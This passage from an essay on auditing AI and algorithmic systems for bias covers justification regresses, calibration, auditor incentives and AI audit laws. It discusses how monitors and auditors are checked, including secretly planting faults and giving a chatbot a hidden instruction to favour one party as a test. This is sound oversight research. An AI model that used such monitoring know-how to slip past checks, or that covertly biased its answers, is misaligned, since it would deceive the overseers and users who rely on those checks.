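The regress of justification goes back to the ancient Greek sceptics. *The Regress Problem* recounts that Sextus Empiricus set it out and Diogenes Laertius later credited it to "Agrippa and his school". If someone keeps asking for reasons, the person answering can give them for ever, argue in a circle, or stop at an unsupported claim. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma. DWP's analysts, for example, took the four-fifths rule from other government statistics. Somebody could defend those statistics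 by saying that American agencies have used the rule since 1978, but then the agencies need a reason for using it. Eventually the defender will probably say that everyone uses the rule, which is circular, or that four-fifths seems about right, which is an unsupported claim.

Foundationalists accept that the regress stops somewhere, because they think some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. An auditor might start from the conviction that nobody should wait longer for money because of their race. This seems as secure as any moral belief, but it is too general for the auditor to use in choosing a fairness measure. People who want equal false-alarm rates across races and people who want flags to be equally likely to be correct for each race can share this conviction, yet their measures conflict when base rates differ.

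Coherentists think that beliefs can support one another without resting on a foundation. An auditor could defend the four-fifths rule by showing that it fits the law, the department's other policies and most people's judgments about particular cases. This is better than using the rule to justify itself, but a campaign group might have an equally coherent set of beliefs that includes a stricter rule.

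Infinitists accept the endless chain. *Epistemic infinitism* (Aikin, 2018) describes their view that justifying reasons must form infinitely long chains that never repeat, and notes that critics wonder whether this amounts to scepticism. No auditor could write out such a chain. A practical version would require the auditor to have another reason ready whenever someone asked for one. This is a reasonable duty, but it doesn't determine when to publish.

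#### Is stopping a value choice?

Auditors do stop in practice, and Johnson suggests in a footnote that values enter at that point. Justification has to end somewhere because scientists eventually have to get on with their theories. She argues that the decision to end it at a particular point is surely practical, so it depends on values other than truth. She offers this as a sketch, and thinks that refuting the value-free ideal would require showing that only such values can end the regress.

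Sterkenburg calls the suggestion natural but replies that it assumes an account of justification on which the designer of an algorithm has to decide to end the chain of justification. A foundationalist would reject that account and say that the chain ends because the last belief needs no further support, whatever anyone decides. Sterkenburg also points out that an engineer can rely on general arguments that philosophers and theorists have already worked out, such as those for Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. An engineer who does this hasn't cut off a line of questioning for the sake of the project.

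The reply works better for learning rules than for audits. An audit has a budget and a deadline, and an official has to sign it, so somebody does decide that the norm has had enough discussion. But a practical reason for stopping need not affect the verdict. Suppose an auditor stops debating the four-fifths rule in March because the money has run out. If another six months of debate would have led to the same rule, the lack of money did not change the result. Johnson's point shows that values influence how people conduct an audit. To show that they changed its outcome, a critic would need a reason to think a longer debate would have ended differently.

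A practical reason for stopping does not support the norm either. The deadline explains why DWP had to use some range in 2025, but it is not evidence that 0.80 to 1.25 was the right one.

### Does the test work?

Even if nobody disputes the auditor's norm, the auditor has to know whether the test detects departures from it. Checking this means seeing whether the test picks out the biased systems, but the auditor needs a good test to know which systems are biased.

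This is a version of the problem of the criterion, which Sextus also described and which is traditionally called "the wheel". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* credits the twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm with reviving it. Chisholm asked two questions, what people know and how they can decide whether they know it, and he saw three ways to respond. A particularist begins with some clear cases of knowledge and uses them to find a criterion. A methodist begins with a criterion and accepts whatever it implies about the cases. A sceptic says that answering either question requires first answering the other, so neither can be answered.

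A methodist auditor would adopt the four-fifths rule and call any system that failed it biased. A particularist would start with systems that are obviously biased, such as a recruitment program that rejects every woman, and keep only the tests that catch them. Hedden's argument about the coins was particularist. He was more confident that the program had treated the people holding the coins fairly than that fairness requires equal false-alarm rates, so he rejected the requirement.

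Chisholm preferred particularism, though he admitted that all three positions beg the question. That includes scepticism, because the sceptic assumes without argument that neither question can be answered on its own. He thought particularism at least allows people to make progress. The philosopher Robert Amico objected that this gave no independent reason to reject the alternatives.

Later philosophers proposed starting with both cases and criteria. In the method of reflective equilibrium, people begin with all their beliefs about both, then drop some, add others and change how much weight each has, until the whole set makes the most sense. Any belief can be revised. An auditor working this way might abandon a test because a plainly fair system failed it, and later change their mind about a system because it failed several good tests.

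This works best where people agree about the clear cases, as nearly everyone would about the recruitment program. But if an auditor asked Democrats and Republicans for examples of obviously slanted chatbot answers, the two lists might have little in common, and tests built from them could produce opposite results.

### Weber's gravitational-wave detector

A dispute in physics shows how scientists have dealt with the same circle. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the tiny disturbances that Einstein's theory predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. It recorded about seven peaks a day, far more than seemed possible, since a universe that gave off so much energy would soon burn itself out. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six,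 and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists needed a good detector to find that out. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He interviewed scientists about why they believed one group over another, and their reasons included the experimenters' personalities, their nationality and the prestige of their universities. From this he concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten objects that scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

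The critics calibrated their bar detectors by sending in pulses of known energy and checking that the detectors registered them. Collins thought this could not end the regress by itself, because the critics had to assume that a pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. One researcher rejected that assumption because a pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a wave acts on all of it. Collins writes that Weber could have defended his results for longer if he had refused to accept the calibration.

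The philosopher Allan Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that the evidence against Weber was much broader than that. The other groups exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. They also analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. Weber's method failed to detect the calibration pulses. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false matches between his two detectors, and he had once reported matches between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin accepts that no rule determines how many such faults should discredit a result, but he thinks the physicists made a reasoned judgment.

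Collins denies that he ever called Weber's critics irrational or said that replication was impossible, so he and Franklin disagree less than it first appears. Collins thinks the dispute ended when physicists stopped taking certain objections seriously. Franklin thinks they had good reasons to stop, and in this case he seems to be right. Weber could have explained away the calibration, but he would have needed separate excuses for the programming error and the four-hour gap.

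Auditors can calibrate their tests too. Before testing a fraud model for age bias, DWP's statisticians could secretly raise the scores of some older claimants in a copy of the data and see whether their test detects the change. They would not need a better auditor to check the result, because they would know what they had altered. Collins's objection still applies, since a planted bias may be cruder than a real one. For example, an AI grader that detects a chatbot's insults to one party might miss slightly weaker arguments on that party's behalf.

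### Better thermometers without a perfect one

The history of the thermometer is more encouraging. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that instrument makers all marked their thermometers by their own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another", according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang. A common scale needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But nobody could confirm that water always boils at the same temperature without already having a reliable thermometer. The Royal Society was still trying to bring order to the subject when it appointed a committee in 1776, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

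Agreeing on the fixed points still left a problem, because thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 °C in melting ice and 100 °C in boiling water but give different readings in between. The NYU notes give an example in which mercury reads 50 °C, alcohol 44 °C and water 26 °C. At most one can be right, and there was no perfect thermometer to check them against.

Chang calls the way out "epistemic iteration". Inquiry starts from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct it, according to The HPS Podcast's introduction to an interview with him. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early instruments because the readings mostly matched what they felt. The instruments were steadier than touch, so people began to use them to correct it. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another.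 If two mercury thermometers made of different glass gave different readings, he could tell that at least one was wrong without knowing the true temperature. The readings of air thermometers matched each other much more closely. The NYU notes quote Chang describing his version of coherentism as "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification". It explains how a measure can improve, but doesn't claim that the starting point was sound.

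An auditor can test an AI grader for consistency, as Regnault did with thermometers, without knowing the right verdict. If the grader changes its verdict when someone swaps the order of two answers, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. Such checks can eliminate bad graders, but a grader that passes them could still be consistently wrong.

The method also works outside physics. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that researchers who test people's sense of smell face the same problems as those who measure physical quantities, and that iteration addresses them in both cases. However, *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* points out that people can standardise the meaning of "temperature" but not the meaning of "quality of life". Political even-handedness looks more like quality of life. Halley's instrument makers had no reason to keep defending their private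 scales once a better one existed, but people who want chatbots to give every party equal space will still disagree with people who want space in proportion to votes, even if every test is perfectly reliable.

### What extra auditors can find

Adding auditors can help a great deal, but only with some kinds of error. Suppose that, by an agreed norm, 1,000 of a department's decisions are biased, and that each of three auditors misses 20% of them. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, the share that all three miss is

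$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. Together they overlook only eight of the 1,000 decisions.

Now suppose that 100 of those decisions are invisible to all three auditors, perhaps because the records leave out the claimants' race. Each auditor still misses 200 decisions in total, but these now consist of the 100 invisible ones and 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. If the auditors' mistakes on the visible decisions are independent, the share that all three miss is

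$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10.1%. More auditors of the same kind would hardly change this.

| Number of auditors | Missed by all, if mistakes are independent | Missed by all, with a 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A shared blind spot also makes auditors look more reliable than they are. A second auditor would find 80% of the biased decisions the first one found if their mistakes were independent, but 89% if they shared the blind spot, because everything the first auditor found lies outside it.

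A statistician could easily draw the wrong conclusion from this. Each auditor has a list of 800 biased decisions, and about 711 decisions are on both lists. Biologists who estimate the number of fish in a lake use the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives

$$\frac{800 \times 800}{711} \approx 900$$

biased decisions in total. The estimate leaves out exactly the 100 decisions that neither auditor could see. To find those, the department would need a different kind of evidence, such as complaints from claimants or records that the auditors did not use.

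Extra auditors can also produce more false accusations. If each of the three wrongly accuses 5% of unbiased systems, and the department acts on any single accusation, it will act against about 14% of unbiased systems. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce that to under 1%, but the auditors would then miss more real bias.

This arithmetic does not help when the norm itself is disputed. Auditors who require flags to be equally trustworthy would all pass DWP's model on nationality, however many there were, while auditors who require equal rates of flagging would all fail it. A vote would show only which norm more auditors held.

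### Verdicts that name their norm

DWP's audit found that its model was 0.83 times as likely to flag couples as single claimants. The department had an interest in a low disparity, and a campaign group might prefer a high one, but anyone who divides the same two shares correctly gets 0.83. That figure is also within the four-fifths range. Only the claim that the model treats couples acceptably depends on whether the four-fifths rule is a good norm.

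A finding that a system departs from a given norm by a given amount can therefore be correct whoever makes it. Whether an audit is neutral depends on its stated aim. If the aim is to measure a model against the four-fifths rule, the rule is part of the aim, and the audit is neutral as long as nothing else influences the count. If the aim is to find out whether the model is fair, the audit is not neutral, because the auditor has to choose a norm that the aim doesn't specify. The regress argument's conclusion therefore holds for audits that claim to settle what is fair, but not for those that claim only to apply a named norm.

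Such verdicts are useful even to people who reject the norm. A claimant who thinks four-fifths is too lax can apply a narrower range to the 0.83 figure. Sometimes nobody needs to choose between norms. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were less often correct. That result fails tests of equal flagging rates and equally accurate flags, as well as DWP's own test. Someone could still defend the model because it finds a lot of fraud, but they would have to argue that this is worth the disparity.

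The condition attached to these verdicts has to include much more than the norm, because the 0.83 also depends on which requests the statisticians counted and over what period. Somebody must judge that the records are good enough, and Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses applies to that judgment too. The norm also has to be precise, because two AI graders could interpret Anthropic's rubric differently. Saying that Llama 4 is 66% even-handed "by this rubric" doesn't specify whose interpretation produced the number.

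A department could also mislead people with correct verdicts, by testing a model against ten norms and publishing only the three the model passed. That gives readers a reason to distrust the selection, but this regress of trust is easier to stop than the other two. Someone with different interests can stop it if they have the same records and run the other seven tests, even if they are no more trustworthy than the department.

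### Does a human have to end the chain?

In his Route Fifty commentary, Shark answers the regress by saying that humans must remain involved at some point, and that human judgment must be the "final arbiter". He also says that people cannot keep up with the scale and complexity of current AI, which is why he wants AI auditors. These two claims are compatible only if the final arbiter and the auditors have different jobs. Shark's proposal roughly divides the work this way, since people would set the standards and interpret the results, and AI systems would do the large-scale checking.

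Appealing to a human does not end the regress of justification. A person who chooses a norm makes a value choice, and someone can ask for that person's reasons just as they could ask for a developer's. In Agrippa's terms, stopping at the human means accepting another assumption without justification.

People are not always more reliable either. Doctors barely corrected the hospital algorithm's bias, and judges in Kentucky added their own disparity to the risk scores. A person who reviews only what the AI auditors report will also never see the cases that all of them missed.

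People can improve reliability when they have information the auditors lack. In the example with three auditors and a blind spot, adding a fourth auditor of the same kind would reduce the share of missed decisions from 10.12% to 10.01%. A caseworker who talked to claimants and recognised half of the missed decisions would reduce it to about 5%. The gain comes from the conversations, so an AI system with access to them might do as well, and a person who saw only the auditors' records might do no better than the auditors.

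A human can also add authority. A minister or a court can have the right to choose a norm on behalf of other people, who can appeal or vote the government out. Nobody has given that right to an AI grader, however accurate it is, or to an anonymous contractor who labels answers for a technology company. The authority comes from holding an office, so being human is not enough.

A body with authority can end an argument without showing who was right. If a court ordered DWP to use a narrower range, the department would have to comply, though officials could still believe the old range was better. They would also know which court to ask for a change.

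## How institutions check the checkers

A court can settle which norm an auditor must use, but someone still has to check whether the auditor did the work and reported it honestly. A claimant who suspects that DWP would hide a bad result needs a reason to believe anyone who tells her it wouldn't. Social scientists have long doubted that appointing someone to watch the auditors is enough.

In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), the sociologist Susan Shapiro explained that societies appoint guardians such as auditors, regulators and insurers because people hand their savings and personal details to strangers whose work they cannot judge. But the guardians are also strangers who know more than the people they protect. If the public responds to each scandal by demanding another guardian, it ends up trusting more strangers than before.

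Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that large organisations have too many transactions for an auditor to check, so auditors came to examine the organisation's own controls instead. A hospital's auditor might confirm that the hospital has a complaints procedure and follows it, without learning whether the staff treat patients well. Power thought that Britain had moved its trust from professionals to auditors while hardly anyone asked whether the audits worked.

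### How the chain can close

Neither argument shows that the chain of guardians must go on for ever. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up that question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to have guards watch a wife because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another, the rules seem unenforceable, since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

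Hurwicz points out that lawmakers write rules for a game of legal moves, but people can also make illegal ones, such as taking a bribe. Enforcement succeeds if the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. A guardian therefore doesn't have to be a good person, as long as cheating would be a bad bargain. Suppose an auditor gains $G$ from a false report and loses $L$ if someone exposes it, which happens with probability $q$. Honesty pays when

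$$qL > G$$

If someone checks one report in five, the loss has to be more than five times the gain.

Somebody has to impose that loss, and Hurwicz gives several reasons why a person might do so without anyone guarding them in turn. He thinks a few officials, whom he calls "intervenors", are simply honest, and that well-run societies try to make them judges. Voters can also act as the top guardians, because corruption hurts them and they can remove a supervisor who tolerates it.

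Ambition can also motivate people to police corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. The officials didn't need to be especially virtuous to do this, because the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

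A chain of checkers can form a circle. In Hurwicz's example, one guard protects the treasure, a second checks the first, a third checks the second, and the first checks the third. This works if being watched keeps people honest, but it gives each guard some leverage over the person who checks them, so the three could easily agree to ignore each other's misconduct.

Hurwicz claims only that enforcement is possible, and he cites Prohibition as a law that nobody enforced effectively. Voters are also a weak guard against technical faults, because few will read a table of flagging rates, though they can punish a minister for a scandal they have heard about.

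### Paying an auditor to find planted faults

An auditor can also fail by being lazy. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting.

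In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who checks files. Suppose that checking a file takes £10 worth of effort, and that a department has secretly planted faults in 10% of the files. It pays £100 when the auditor reports a planted fault and £11.11 when the auditor clears a clean file. On average, the auditor earns the following per file:

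| What the auditor does | Average pay | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the file and reports truthfully | £20 | £10 | £10 |
| Skips the check and clears every file | £10 | £0 | £10 |
| Skips the check and reports a fault every time | £10 | £0 | £10 |

At these rates, checking and skipping pay equally well, so slightly higher payments make checking the better choice. Planting faults less often takes less work but requires larger rewards. If only 1% of the files contained a planted fault, the payment for finding one would have to be about £1,000. Rahman acknowledges that real budgets may be too small for this.

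Rahman also addresses the regress. A monitor might find a shortcut that no test could distinguish from proper monitoring. But a shortcut that always gives the same information as the full job catches other people's misconduct just as well, so the employer can let the monitor use it. The monitor might then find a shortcut to the shortcut, and so on. Rahman proves that, under reasonable assumptions such as a limited number of possible actions, this process must end in some behaviour that the monitor cannot profitably abandon without risking detection.

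Organisations used covert tests long before anyone proved this. The American airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' X-ray screens. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the patrols, and police departments in New York dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

But Ann's deal has a flaw that matters for bias audits. If a cashier stole money on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob would report the mismatch truthfully and lose his wage. In Rahman's model the worker's own pay discourages this kind of theft, but people commission a bias audit because they don't know whether the system is biased. The remedy is to reward the auditor only on cases with a known answer and pay a flat fee for the rest. Employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks,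 do something similar when they mix in images whose quality they already know.

To test the auditor of a fraud model, someone could prepare 40 sets of artificial records. In 20 of them, the model would flag every age group at the same rate, and in the other 20 it would flag older claimants too often. The auditor would receive these mixed with real records and indistinguishable from them. An auditor who misses half of such faults would catch 18 or more of the 20 only about once in 5,000 attempts, so a score of 18 is good evidence that the auditor can detect faults of that kind. To test a chatbot's auditor, the tester could give the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue slightly less well for one party.

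The owner of the model should not plant the faults. Rahman shows that his contract breaks down if the worker under observation also runs the test and pays the monitor, because the worker can then save money by rigging it. He also admits that the contract is vulnerable to collusion, since anyone who knows where the faults are can tell the auditor. As a partial defence, Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest varying a monitor's rewards at random and letting only the monitor know them. A company trying to bribe an auditor would then not know how much to offer. They add that whether this is the best policy depends on what the two sides already know about each other.

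### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A large experiment in India tested several of these theoretical ideas together. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to find out whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

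Gujarat already had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). For most plants, this was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

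The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
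- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they didn't look suspiciously good. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' pollution readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary).

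A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution from these plants had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for large violations.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. This is good evidence for Hurwicz's view. It also shows that the chain can be short, because adding one layer, the technical agency, and changing who chose and paid the auditors were together enough to remove most of the false reports.

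The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy itself helped. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries or countries, but they cite some evidence from finance, a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

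Even a long chain of spot checks would be cheap. If each layer repeats a fifth of the previous layer's work, 1,000 audits need 200 checks, then 40, then eight, then one or two. The total cost of an endless chain would be

$$1 + 0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.2} = 1.25$$

times the cost of the original audits, if a check costs as much as an audit. In practice the chain would run out of cases after four or five layers. Nobody would check the last checkers, but they would be looking at so few cases that a dishonest one could do little damage.

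### The people who audit AI systems

AI auditing is much less organised than this. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) carried out the first comprehensive survey of the field. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits to some degree, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 replies to a questionnaire. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, told them that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

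Two cases from the hiring industry show what can go wrong without agreed rules. The screening company pymetrics had academics audit its software and published the full method and results. Other researchers objected in an open letter that the company had marketed the study as a third-party audit, although it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics faulted HireVue, a competitor, for misrepresenting the results of its audit and for making readers sign a confidentiality agreement before they could see the report.

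Most of the "independent" auditors that lawmakers have called for are second-party auditors, because the audited company hires them. Gujarat's auditors were also second-party under the old system, for the same reason. The survey's recommendations include mandatory audits against clearly defined standards, publication of key findings for peer review, and a formal way to evaluate auditors, possibly with accreditation.

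#### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers must commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. But the city set no pass mark, so an employer can publish very unequal selection rates and still comply with this law, though other discrimination laws apply.

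The auditor also has a lot of discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit may leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the employer discloses this. The rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino studied audits under the law and built software to automate them. They ran into problems with the groups the law covers, the measures it uses and the reliability of the data.

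Many employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. Some of the other 373 employers may have broken the law, some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tool falls outside the legal definition because a person makes the final choice. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to each employer.

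New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

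This is roughly the chain that Hurwicz described. The comptroller is elected, answers to voters across the state and gains from exposing another agency's failures. But his staff examined whether the department enforced the law, not whether the published audits were right. They also noted that the department had trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Inspectors with the power to demand a company's purchase records might find those violations, but another office that reads company websites would not.

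#### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has a stronger enforcer. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has assessed and reduced the risks its service poses to elections and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The first reports came out in late 2024.

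A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The European Commission receives the reports, can run its own investigations and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The law forbids fees that depend on the result and restricts what other work the auditor can do for the platform. But the platform picks its auditor and can keep the same one for ten years. Gujarat limited auditors to three years and its audits were still unreliable, so rotation alone looks like a weak safeguard. The auditor also has to interpret phrases such as "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, so two honest firms could read the same record of a platform's election policies and reach different opinions.

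#### Accreditation and peer review

Accreditation adds a check on auditors before they start work. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it, and an accreditation body examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. In 2025, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers of AI management systems.

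Somebody then has to check the accreditation bodies. Under a 2008 regulation, each EU country may have only one national accreditation body, which must operate on a not-for-profit basis and submit to regular evaluation by its counterparts in other countries. This is close to Hurwicz's circle of guards. The accreditors have little reason to compete for customers, and a careless one could damage the reputation of the certificates they all rely on. But an accreditor that criticises another may later be evaluated by it.

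The larger weakness is the one Power described. A certificate for an AI management system confirms that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks. A company that had chosen a lenient norm could follow those procedures perfectly and still sell a biased hiring tool. Adding planted faults would help, because they test whether a certifier can find a problem and not only whether its paperwork is in order.

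### The AI Civil Rights Act and the White House accord

The AI Civil Rights Act, which US Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono introduced in September 2024, would require several layers of audit. According to a 2024 article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would apply to developers of AI systems that affect jobs, housing, benefits and similar matters, and to organisations that use those systems. They would first have to consider whether harm was plausible. If it was, they would have to hire an independent auditor before putting the system into use.

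Organisations using a system would also review it every year and bring in an auditor if they found harm. Developers would then review all their customers' assessments. Many of the reports would go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, within 30 days.

IAPP points out that the bill does not directly address who would audit the auditors. Also, an independent auditor gets involved only if the company itself concludes that harm is plausible or has occurred. A company that looked carelessly would find less harm and so pay for less auditing. Another bill, the VET AI Act, would require the government's standards institute to write detailed guidelines for outside evaluators, which would make their work easier to compare.

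The White House has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
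- an internal team that checks those controls
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as leaving the companies to police themselves. The text mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start".

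The companies have since agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from 4 December, says that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have a board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, as of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

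The accord is mainly about dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so it may do little about bias. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A company that intended its chatbot to favour one party could pass that test. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, which could make the auditors answerable to someone outside the companies.

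The table compares these arrangements with the new system in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the norm | Who pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The law, which sets pollution limits | A central fund | A technical agency, by spot checks | The state regulator and the courts |
| New York City's hiring law | The city, which sets a measure but no pass mark | The employer or the software's vendor | The city department, in principle | Elected officials and the courts |
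| EU Digital Services Act | EU law in broad terms, and auditors in detail | The platform | The European Commission | The EU's courts |
| Accredited certification | Standards bodies, and the company in detail | The company seeking a certificate | An accreditation body | Peer review among accreditors |
| AI Civil Rights Act (proposed) | Congress and the FTC | The developer or user of the system | Not directly addressed | The FTC and the courts |
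| White House accord | The companies | The company | A committee of the company's board | The same board |

In every arrangement except the experiment, the audited organisation or its supplier hires the auditor. The researchers thought this feature of Gujarat's old system gave auditors a reason to lie. Nothing about AI prevents a regulator from assigning auditors at random and paying them from an industry levy. The hard part would be finding enough competent auditors with no ties to the few leading companies.

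### When honest auditors disagree

All these devices work best when the next checker has a fact to confirm. The technical agency in Gujarat could visit the same chimney and repeat the auditor's reading. It could tell whether the auditor had reported the pollution correctly, but not whether the legal limit was too lenient for people living nearby.

A bias audit contains both kinds of question. If two auditors get DWP's ratio of 0.83 for couples and disagree only about the cut-off, neither is lying and a spot check would find nothing wrong. If one gets 0.83 and the other 0.95, at least one has made a mistake or cheated, and a third person can repeat the calculation.

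The pattern of results across many audits can also reveal dishonesty. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just under the legal limit. If hundreds of hiring audits produced unusually many ratios just above 0.80, the four-fifths cut-off, an inspector would have good reason to look at those audits first, because a disagreement over values would not usually produce such a cluster.

Rewarding auditors for accuracy can do harm if an institution hasn't first settled which norm they should apply. Suppose a tester plants a "fault" by making a chatbot give a small party less space than a large one, then pays auditors who report it. An auditor who thinks space should match a party's share of the vote would clear the chatbot and lose the payment. After a few such losses, the auditor would probably start reporting by the tester's norm. That is fine if the tester has announced the norm and only wants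 someone to apply it, but the auditors' later agreement would not show that equal space is the better rule.

Hurwicz's voters can choose between norms, which an accreditor or a spot checker has no authority to do. But a majority may be content with a system that treats a minority badly. For example, many of the non-UK nationals whom DWP's model flagged so often cannot vote in British general elections. They would have to rely on the courts or on other people's votes to get a different norm.

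## Making value choices visible without removing them

DWP disclosed that it used the four-fifths rule to decide which disparities in its fraud model were notable. Disclosure didn't change the rule or any claimant's score. But anyone who prefers a narrower range of acceptable ratios can apply it to the published results, and a claimants' group can ask DWP why it chose the wider one. Disclosing a value choice doesn't remove it, but it lets other people contest the choice, compare it with alternatives or rerun the audit under another norm. How much they can do depends on what the institution publishes and who reads it.

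### What different disclosures reveal

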